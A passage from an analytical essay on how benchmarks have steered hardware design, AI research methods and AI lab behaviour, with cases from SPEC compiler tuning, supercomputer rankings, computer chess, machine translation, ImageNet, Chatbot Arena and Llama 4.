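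The engineer responsible wrote that the problem existed only because the source code was frozen, which is unusually direct causal evidence. The result was a correct optimisation that could help the occasional customer with a similar loop, so "gaming" may be too harsh a word for it. But the compiler engineers could have spent that time on programs that customers ran. McCalpin also reviewed the fourteen floating-point programs in the suite and concluded that six were definitely not representative of what people bought computers to do.

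### Intel's compiler and the 2024 notice

The tuning continued despite thirty years of repairs. In February 2024 SPEC attached a notice to thousands of results from its CPU 2017 suite. According to the notice on one of these results (SPEC, 2023), SPEC ruled that the compiler had sped up one program, xalancbmk, using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". Xalancbmk converts XML documents into web pages and other formats.

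ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found the notice on results produced with 2022 versions of Intel's compiler, but not on those produced with version 2023.2.3. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600 affected results, most of them from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

A follow-up, ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, compared two servers whose processors had the same number of nearly identical cores. The newer processor, which ran at a higher clock speed and used the newer compiler, was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimated that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs, raising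 it by even 5% through one program alone takes a 63% gain on that program.

This is a fairly clear case of score gaming. The compiler optimisation left Intel's processors unchanged, and it relied on knowledge of SPEC's data, which can't benefit an ordinary customer's program. It seems to have had no purpose other than raising the score.

SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation and left the old ones online with the notice attached. By then, Intel had already removed the optimisation and launched the next generation of processors, so for much of the time that buyers were comparing fourth-generation processors, the scores they saw were inflated.

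CPU 2017 has since reached retirement too. SPEC released its successor in May 2026 and planned to stop accepting CPU 2017 results six months later. SPEC says the new suite contains 52 benchmarks in four groups and still combines the results in each group with a geometric mean. Each group has 12 to 14 programs, so a tenfold gain on one program would raise the group's score by 18–21%. Making suites larger has therefore done less than one might expect to limit the effect of a single program. SPEC relies at least as much on baseline scores, reviewing submissions and replacing programs that vendors have learned to exploit.

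So far the compilers changed and the hardware did not, but SPEC's programs could plausibly affect hardware too. In its announcement of the new suite, SPEC (2026) says that thousands of people use gem5, a tool for designing new processors, and can test their ideas on SPEC's programs. If those programs are unlike customers' software, a designer could choose the wrong chip. Without a documented design decision to show that this has happened, it is only a possibility.

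### Clock speed and the Pentium 4

Clock speed is the best-known case in which a number may have shaped the chip itself. It is the number of cycles a processor runs through each second, and for years it was the figure that buyers of personal computers knew. By itself it doesn't determine speed:

running time = number of instructions ÷ (instructions per cycle × cycles per second)

A 1.5 GHz chip that completes 0.8 instructions per cycle on a program takes exactly as long as a 1.2 GHz chip that completes 1. Chip makers had exploited this kind of gap between advertised and actual speed before. Slater observed in 1992 that MIPS ratings were popular again because the new SuperSPARC chip, which ran at 40 MHz and could start up to three instructions per cycle, had a peak rating of 120. It could not sustain that rate, since many instructions have to wait for the results of others.

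Intel launched the Pentium 4 in late 2000. Its pipeline divided the work on each instruction into about 20 stages, roughly twice as many as the Pentium III's. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. But a processor also predicts which instructions will come next, and when a prediction is wrong, a longer pipeline means more unfinished work to throw away. The first models ran at up to 1.5 GHz, and on some programs they were no faster than a 1 GHz Pentium III.

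Intel appears to have distorted its design by giving up work per cycle to advertise more gigahertz, but the evidence for that motive is circumstantial. A long pipeline can also make a processor faster, as long as the clock speeds up by more than the work per cycle falls. Later Pentium 4s reached 3.8 GHz and easily outran any Pentium III. The sequence of events alone doesn't rule out that Intel's engineers would have chosen the same design even if buyers had ignored clock speed.

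Intel seems to have abandoned the design because higher clock speeds produced too much heat, not because a better metric replaced clock speed. In 2006 it moved to the Core 2 processors, which had shorter pipelines and lower clock speeds but ran most software faster. AMD, Intel's main rival, had started selling chips under model numbers in 2001 to draw attention away from clock speed, and Intel later adopted model numbers too. The new labels may have made chips with lower clock speeds easier to sell, but Intel would have had to change the design anyway.

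### LINPACK and the design of supercomputers

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, or HPL. This benchmark solves a large set of linear equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, as in matrix300, and if the matrices are split into suitable blocks, the processor can use each number many times after loading it. The score therefore depends mainly on how fast a machine can do arithmetic.

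People have gamed the LINPACK benchmark in crude ways. Mashey mentions a Fortran compiler that searched a program for the name "DONGARRA", after Jack Dongarra, who helped create LINPACK. If the name was there, the compiler treated the program as the benchmark and produced perfect code for it.

Dongarra himself later raised a more serious problem. Dongarra and Heroux (2013), in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, recall that in the early 1990s the ranking was a good guide to how machines would perform on full applications, so designing for a higher HPL score also made those applications faster. By 2013 the ranking was no longer a good guide. They warned that designing for HPL "can actually lead to design choices that are wrong" for real workloads, or add parts that a machine doesn't need.

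Their argument depends on how programs use memory. Many scientific programs, such as simulations of air or water flow, divide space into points and link each point only to its neighbours. The resulting equations form a matrix that is almost entirely zeros. The program does very little arithmetic with each number it loads, and those numbers are scattered around memory, so a machine with faster arithmetic but the same memory will hardly run it any faster.

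Their example is Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that topped the list in November 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes had an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that excels at matrix multiplication. During the HPL run, the GPUs held all the data and did all the floating-point work. When researchers first moved real applications to Titan, the programs typically ran on the ordinary processors, with only selected parts sent to the GPUs.

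Titan shows that a top HPL score could be a poor guide to what scientists would get from a machine in its early years. It doesn't show that Oak Ridge chose GPUs to rank higher, so it isn't evidence that the ranking distorted design. Dongarra and Heroux also expected researchers to redesign their applications so that more of the work suited such hardware. Their warning is more credible because Dongarra had good reason to defend LINPACK. But they were also proposing their own benchmark, and they named no machine whose designers had made a worse choice to rank higher.

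The proposed benchmark was High Performance Conjugate Gradients, or HPCG. It starts with a guess at the solution to a set of equations and improves it step by step, using a matrix of mostly zeros. The proposed rules forbade shortcuts that exploit regular patterns in the matrix. A good score requires fast memory access and fast communication between processors, and extra arithmetic speed adds little.

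The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, performs very differently on the two benchmarks. It entered the list in first place in June 2026. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives its HPL speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second, and its HPCG speed as 22.00 petaflop/s, about a hundredth of that. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflop/s, so LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on HPL and 0.8% on HPCG.

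The second figure doesn't mean that LineShine is badly designed. The previous leader, the American El Capitan, also ran HPCG at about 1% of its HPL speed, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). On machines of this size, memory can't supply data nearly as fast as the processors can use it.

Differences in rank reveal more about design. In November 2025 the Japanese machine Fugaku was seventh on HPL but second on HPCG. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), it still led the American machine Frontier, by 16.00 petaflop/s to 14.05. Yet Frontier has passed one exaflop/s on HPL, and Fugaku has not. A buyer whose programs resemble HPCG would choose differently from one who looked only at the main list.

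HPCG didn't replace HPL. Its inventors wanted to keep HPL because it has a long history and the public understands it. In Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents*, Heroux later described the two scores as "bookends", with the speeds of real applications lying between them. The number of machines with HPCG results grew from 15 to more than 60 in the eighteen months to late 2015.

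It is much harder to find a machine whose design HPCG changed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Supercomputing under a new lens* reports that Trinity, a machine shared by two American weapons laboratories, ranked seventh on LINPACK and third on HPCG, and that HPCG better reflected the choices behind its design. That suggests the laboratories were already buying for their own applications while LINPACK set the public ranking. If so, LINPACK distorted designs less than Dongarra and Heroux feared, at least among buyers who knew exactly what they would run. However, Sandia helped develop HPCG, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison.

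LineShine uses only ordinary processors, while the other four machines above one exaflop/s all use accelerators such as GPUs. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the Shenzhen centre could not get American GPUs because of export controls. It built LineShine without them and took first place on both benchmarks. A team that could buy any hardware and cared only about its HPL rank would probably have used GPUs.

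LineShine kept first place in the TOP500 in November 2026, but only 27 of the 500 machines on that list were new, the fewest since the ranking began. Demand for advanced hardware was at a record high. According to 翁, much of the new hardware was going to AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers. The companies building those data centres had work for them and paying customers, and they spent far more than any supercomputing laboratory without needing a place in the ranking.

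## Have benchmarks held a research field to one method before?

SPEC could drop matrix300 from its suite, and buyers soon had other programs for comparing machines. Research fields may be harder to redirect. A researcher who picks a method depends on its software, the know-how around it and the help available from colleagues, all of which improve as more people use the method. An early lead on a benchmark could therefore lock a field into one method.

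### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur worked out how this can happen in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that led to his article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful with every earlier adopter. For someone who prefers B, the payoffs are:

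payoff from A = a + s × n_A

payoff from B = b + s × n_B

Here a and b are what A and B would be worth to that person if nobody else used them, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the benefit that each one adds. The person goes against their own preference and picks A once

n_A − n_B > (b − a) ÷ s

Suppose this group prefers B by 10 units and each adopter adds 1 unit to the value of the option they choose. The group switches to A once A leads by more than 10 adopters. From then on both groups choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another adopter.

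Until one technology locks in, the lead rises and falls depending on who happens to arrive. If the other group prefers A just as strongly, each technology has an even chance of winning, and one locks in after an average of 121 people. Under the gambler's ruin formula, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this problem, starting five adopters ahead raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

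The worse technology can win. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 per adopter, and B is worth 5 at first and gains 2. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 20 adopters, A is worth 30 to the next person, but B would have been worth 45 if those 20 people had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 5 would have been enough to get people onto B at the start, but it would now take more than 25, because B is still worth only 5. This is why Arthur thought ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily undo lock-in.

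The people in Arthur's model can't delay their choice or change it later. Researchers can switch methods between papers, so lock-in should be weaker in science than for something like the railway gauges discussed in the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*. Each railway gains from using the same track width as its neighbours.

A method can dominate without being locked in. It may work best, or it may only score best on the current benchmark, in which case a new benchmark should be enough to change what people choose. A method is locked in, in Arthur's sense, only if people keep using it even under a new benchmark because of the tools and skills that have built up around it.

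### Chess programs and brute force

Computer chess had a clear measure of success long before most of AI did. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Shannon described two approaches. A "Type-A" program examines every legal move to a certain depth, while a "Type-B" program examines only the moves that look promising, as people do. Shannon preferred Type B, but he explained in detail only how to build Type A, using a procedure called minimax.

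Minimax assumes the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move X allows replies that leave the program 3 points ahead or 5 points behind, and move Y allows replies that leave it 1 point ahead or level. Then X is worth −5 and Y is worth 0, so the program plays Y. The points come from a rough count of pieces and positions, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9, so the programmer doesn't have to know much about chess.

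The drawback of Type A is the number of positions it has to examine. Ensmenger puts the average at 38 legal moves per turn, so looking six turns ahead (three for each side) means examining about 3 billion positions. A Type-B program that considered five moves per turn would examine only about 16,000. But programmers found a shortcut for Type A called alpha–beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that Y is worth 0, it can stop examining X as soon as it finds the reply that leaves it 5 points behind, since X can't be worth more than that. At best, this cuts the 3 billion positions to about 110,000 without changing the program's choice.

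Researchers measured chess programs by tournament results and by the Elo ratings that human players already used. Minimax programs improved on both measures as computers got faster. After the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that science had suffered for this success. In *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989), he complained that chess programming had taken on the characteristics "of a sport and of a business". In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he compared the field to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing and ending up with "very fast fruit flies". He named three human abilities that the programs lacked: picking out promising moves, rejecting a move because a similar one had failed in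 a similar position, and dividing the board into regions to analyse separately. He wrote that people could play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, but that the programs of the day could not search such a board deeply.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. With that goal met, chess lost much of its value as a measure of AI. This brute-force search failed at Go, where a player can have up to 361 possible moves. In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs. Five years later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, using neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions. Its successor AlphaZero then beat a leading conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

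McCarthy was therefore right about the value of picking out promising moves. He was less right to call dividing the board "absolutely necessary for Go", since AlphaGo had no separate step for it.

There is good evidence that tournaments pushed chess programmers towards brute force. According to McCarthy, programs played better once they stopped discarding moves early, because they had sometimes discarded good ones. But minimax was also easy to program, and one version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, so hobbyists would probably have liked it even without tournaments.

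The evidence that chess held back AI as a whole is much weaker. Ensmenger argues that chess drew researchers away from more general work, but nobody can observe what they would have done instead. The networks behind AlphaGo also needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s. Not everyone accepted that brute force was a departure from AI, either. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) rejects IBM's claim that its machine didn't use AI as inaccurate and harmful to the field.

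As a remedy, McCarthy proposed contests that admitted only programs running under severe limits on computation. He had already suggested new kinds of competition in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989). According to Ensmenger, people tried changing the rules of chess slightly to discourage brute force, but the field kept pursuing ordinary tournament victories. Conventional chess may have been harder to replace as a measure than brute force was as a method, because it had a large audience, a rating system and a century of recorded games, and a new contest had none of these.

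### How funders introduced shared tasks

Most of AI had no measure of progress comparable to a chess rating. Its main American funder, the military research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few well-connected laboratories and knew little about what they produced. According to a history quoted in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), managers of one DARPA programme judged progress partly from speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

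By the mid-1980s research funding was shrinking, and speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Each team would write a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would run it on recordings the team had never seen and count the correct words. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program used explicit rules. The company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from examples which sounds are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", so BBN's narrow win was a surprise. Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical model won decisively.

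The earliest of these contests helped a neglected method displace an established one. Researchers had argued for years about whether rules or statistics worked better, and counting the words each system got right settled the question in two years, at least for speech.

The format became known as the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says its modern form includes tasks, a scoring rule, a separate set of training examples and a public leaderboard. The format soon spread beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says a graduate student, David Aha, created an online collection of datasets that many researchers used. Koch and Peterson write that leading conferences eventually expected a paper to report a new best score.

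Koch and Peterson also describe how researchers lost a reason to build programs that learn from little data. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed a tenth of the data but scored slightly lower would have stood out. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables of accuracy alone, where the same method would just have looked worse.

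### Machine translation

Machine translation followed speech recognition in adopting statistical methods. From about 1990, researchers at IBM and elsewhere built systems that learned from large collections of translated text which words and phrases tended to correspond. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, an automatic score that became the standard. BLEU calculates the share of the machine's words that also appear in a human translation, and does the same for its runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

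BLEU rewards matching the wording of a human translation more than matching its meaning. Suppose the human translation is "the committee rejected the plan on Monday" and the machine produces "on Monday the committee turned down the plan". The machine's sentence is fine, and six of its eight words match. But only three of its seven pairs of adjacent words match, and none of its three-word runs do, so it scores zero. Calculating BLEU over a whole test set avoids such zeros, but still favors the human translation's wording. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that BLEU greatly underrated a rule-based system relative to human judgments. The metric probably gave statistical systems an unfair advantage over older, rule-based ones.

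That bias was unlikely to hurt neural translation systems, since they also learn from human translations. Their problem was that they arrived early. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to work by Forcada and Ñeco in 1997, yet statistical systems stayed dominant until the mid-2010s. In 2014 a neural system from Google scored 34.8 on a shared English–French test, compared with 33.3 for a standard statistical system and 37.0 for the best statistical system. Two years later Google began moving its public translator to neural networks.

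Lotfi and colleagues use this case to show how benchmarks can put newcomers at a disadvantage. Besides developing a new approach, a researcher must match the scores of an established method that has been tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues don't think benchmarks prevented neural translation, since a benchmark eventually confirmed that it worked.

Even the evidence for a delay is thin. The 2014 system took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors, and nobody had comparable hardware in 1997. Koch and Peterson date the first demonstration that such chips could greatly speed up neural networks to 2007. Benchmarks could therefore account for only about seven of the seventeen years, and researchers spent part of that time learning how to train large networks.

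### Neural networks and support vector machines

In the late 1990s many machine learning researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, or SVMs. An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training an SVM reliably finds that boundary, whereas training a neural network could end in a poor solution, so researchers had to repeat the training and adjust settings by feel.

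According to Lotfi and colleagues, SVMs appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the era, and following those benchmarks misled the field. Koch and Peterson's history doesn't quite fit this account, since they describe the main methods of the time as reasonably competitive in accuracy. SVMs also had mathematical guarantees that attracted researchers, and neural networks were slow and awkward to train.

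The scores on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also count against the idea that benchmarks drove researchers away from neural networks. In 1998 the best neural networks and the best SVMs both misread less than 1% of the test digits. By 2003 a neural network had reached 0.4%, better than any SVM. Researchers who followed MNIST alone would have had little reason to drop neural networks. Theory and convenience probably mattered more, at least in image recognition. People overlooked how much neural networks could improve with more data and computing power, which scores on one small dataset couldn't show.

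Hardware is the other part of the explanation. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games, do this far faster than the ordinary processors of the 1990s could. Other methods could not use these chips nearly as well.

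AlexNet made this obvious when it won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The competition tested how well programs could name the objects in photographs, and supplied more than a million labelled examples. AlexNet's error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was size, since graphics processors let AlexNet's designers use 60 million adjustable parameters, up from about 10,000 in LeNet.

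Research on neural networks took off in 2013. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had carried a stigma. He thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet, acceptance might have taken many more years, and perhaps would still not have come by 2023.

Arthur's model helps explain why the result persuaded people. In the model, someone chooses a new technology only if its own advantage is larger than everything the established one has gained from its existing users. An 11-point lead was large enough, and researchers already accepted the test, so they didn't have to rely on the winners' own claims.

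The timing makes ImageNet a plausible cause of the sudden change. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the shift. But Koch and Peterson note that neural networks were making similar progress on other image datasets and in language, so the networks would probably have become dominant without ImageNet, perhaps several years later.

### What happened after neural networks won

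Koch and Peterson examined about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while output on rival methods stayed roughly flat, so the rivals' share of the fast-growing field shrank rapidly. They attribute this partly to career incentives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

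*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, apparently a later version of their study, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are especially good at. Large networks are also hard to understand, so they are difficult to judge by anything except their scores.

Money and hardware also favored neural networks. Google and Facebook had the data and computers that large networks needed, and academics came to depend on them. Chip makers began designing processors for neural networks, and Hooker warns that this makes it more expensive to try methods that run badly on these chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, for instance by writing software for unusual chips before they are widely available. That seems right, but influencing hardware is much easier for a researcher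 with a large budget.

Of all these cases, deep learning since 2013 looks most like Arthur's model, because so many of its advantages grew with the number of users. But it is a poor example of a field stuck with an inferior method. Koch and Peterson themselves think AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted narrow tests and outside direction. Neural networks are harder to interpret than some of the methods they replaced and need far more electricity, but nobody has shown that another approach would have done as well with the same investment.

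### Do benchmarks eliminate ideas too early?

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have worked well so far, but worry about ideas whose use nobody can yet see. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolves for one purpose and later serves another. Bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Similarly, the mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors.

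Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks favour whatever scores well today and so impose an "exaptation tax" on other ideas, which may not survive long enough to find a second use. They point to the LSTM, a neural network for processing sequences, published in 1997. It attracted little attention for about a decade, while support vector machines were in fashion, and later powered voice assistants. Lotfi and colleagues are most concerned about research on safety and interpretability, where people disagree about what success means and nobody has established that higher scores bring it closer.

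The main weakness of this evidence is a selection effect, since the list can only include ideas that survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't point to the ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will matter. That is a reasonable argument for protecting some ideas whose value is uncertain, but it doesn't show how much effort a field should devote to them.

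Lotfi and colleagues cite direct evidence of narrowing. Klinger and colleagues analyzed 110,000 AI papers and found that the range of topics had stagnated, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities did. But Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs, the role of industry and agreement on methods that work all contribute to the narrowing.

Some of their examples also fit the opposite conclusion. They credit attention, the technique behind today's language models, to a translation community with its own standards. But that community was among the heaviest users of benchmarks, and the inventors of attention tested it with the BLEU metric on a shared translation task. Another example is the generative adversarial network, a 2014 method for generating images. The paper that introduced it did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the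 paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it anyway.

Benchmarks are more likely to rank the wrong method first when the leading methods have similar scores. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that the ranking of methods can depend on which test set people happen to use, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Accidents like these could hardly have reversed an 11-point gap. In Arthur's model, they matter most at the start, when a few adopters can decide the outcome.

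The statistician David Donoho argues, in Lotfi and colleagues' fair summary, that when researchers share data and code and compete on the same problem, anyone can check a result and build on it the next day, with almost no need to coordinate. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that benchmarks worked even though practitioners broke a basic rule of statistics by putting their test sets online for everyone to reuse. But Benjamin Recht, commenting on Donoho, pointed out that a community working this way concentrates on goals where it can make steady, measurable gains and ignores the rest.

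Donoho's argument is strongest when an outsider's method does better on the existing measure. BBN's program transcribed more words correctly, and AlexNet labelled more photographs correctly. An AI system designed to help people may not do better on the existing measure. Model B in the earlier example saves the expert more time than Model A but finishes fewer tasks alone, so it would lose on even a fairly run autonomy benchmark. Its developers would need a contest with different rules, as McCarthy wanted for chess.

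## Who rewards a lab for a high score?

The developers of Model B would want a contest with different rules only if they gained something by winning it. High scores can currently bring a lab customers, investment and publicity, and labs' own safety rules tie some release decisions to test results. Labs advertise their scores, which shows that they value them. It is harder to show that a score has changed a lab's plans, which would take evidence such as a model built for a particular test or a release that depended on the result.

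### Launch announcements

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a blog post with a selection of benchmark scores. The main readers are journalists and people who might use the model or build products on it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers featured in such announcements in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese developers. Together, the 11 released 139 models, reported at least one score for 112 of them, and featured 231 different benchmarks.

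Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

With so many benchmarks to choose from, a lab can nearly always find some that make its model look good. If four labs had equally good models and ran the same 40 tests, each would come first on about ten by chance and could build its announcement around those ten. Labs also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but labs presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it. xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

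Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". This is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks steer research, since a lab that picks its benchmarks after training a model wasn't guided by them. The few tests that most labs report are more likely to steer research.

Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics, at least in part. Six test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and three test coding. During 2025, though, announcements featured these skills less and the skills of autonomous agents more. The dataset's 12 benchmarks for "strategic planning", which test whether a model can plan and carry out the steps towards a goal, were all new that year.

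The dataset doesn't record whether a benchmark involves a human partner, so we can't count exactly how many do. But none of its 22 skill categories covers people working with an AI. Even writing style, where users' tastes matter most, is defined as a category judged by another language model.

Some popular benchmarks are openly designed to measure progress towards matching people. MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, is meant to track progress towards AI that equals the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. According to the framework cited in the MMMU paper, industries could then start to substitute machines for human labour.

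Labs increasingly write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped create and then used on its own models. Just over half dated from 2025. This makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark influenced what a lab built or reflected plans the lab already had. OpenAI's GDPval may have encouraged the company to train models for office work, but the company had probably already decided to do so when it commissioned the tasks.

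Labs seem to keep citing a test after flaws in it are reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after the criticism. A benchmark's fame may matter more to a lab's marketing than the accuracy of its answers.

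### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

A public leaderboard gives a lab less control over which score people see. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into points, much as chess ratings do:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%. People only judge the answers in this test, and their votes record which answer they preferred, not whether it saved them time.

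Labs compete hard for first place on Chatbot Arena. In November 2024, a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) suspected in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that labs were testing several versions at once, because a week is too short to develop a new model. The site let some developers test models privately without publishing every result. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google, but found none from academic labs.

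Testing many variants helps because every score is partly luck. Two of the scores that Singh and colleagues report had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If a lab entered 27 identical copies of a model, the best one would score about two standard deviations too high on average, or roughly 20 points. The lab would gain more from variants that really differ.

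Singh and colleagues tried this themselves on a small scale. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The error ranges overlapped in both cases, so the experiment mostly confirms that ranks on the site depended partly on luck.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, disputes the 100-point figure. It also defended its policy by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases. If that model then collects new votes, most of the effect of luck should disappear from its score.

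But the lab would still have released whichever variant the voters liked best. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often end up with several candidates with different strengths, and that a clear lead on the leaderboard can decide which one they release. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the site's defence on related grounds, arguing that a lab that can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the low scorers has every reason to game the system.

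Labs that take part also gain data, because they see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A lab could therefore raise its rank a good deal without making a generally better model. The experiment doesn't show that any lab did this. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

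Meta's Llama 4 is a more direct case. The company advertised second place for its Maverick model, but the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta stated in fine print that it had "optimized" the entry "for conversationality". The leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

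Meta tuned a model to please leaderboard voters, then advertised the result alongside a different product. This score gaming is good evidence that a score can change what a lab makes, but much weaker evidence that scores set a lab's overall direction, since tuning an extra variant takes few resources compared with training a new model. The leaderboard also rewarded pleasant conversation rather than autonomous work.

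### Investors and the press

Investors need a number they can project into the future, and METR's time horizon is much better suited to that than a leaderboard rank. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay that calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's doubling time of about seven months. Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI, expects agents to reliably complete a day's worth of human work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

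The last forecast is a very long extrapolation. Sequoia put the reliable limit at about 30 minutes when it wrote. A century of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 400,000 times longer, or nearly 19 doublings, and METR had observed only about a dozen doublings since 2019. The first forecast may be too cautious, since a month later METR measured a 12-hour horizon, although only at 50% success.

Sequoia also tells company founders what to build. It describes the AI products of 2023 and 2024 as "talkers" and those of 2026 and 2027 as "doers", and expects users to go from doing work themselves to managing a team of agents. It thanks Noam Brown of OpenAI and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, among others, for reviewing drafts, so the labs had some influence on how investors described their work.

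The essay shows that Sequoia, a leading investor, uses the chart to explain a bet, but not that the chart caused the bet. Sequoia also lists agents already on sale for law, medicine and recruiting, which might have persuaded the firm even without the chart.

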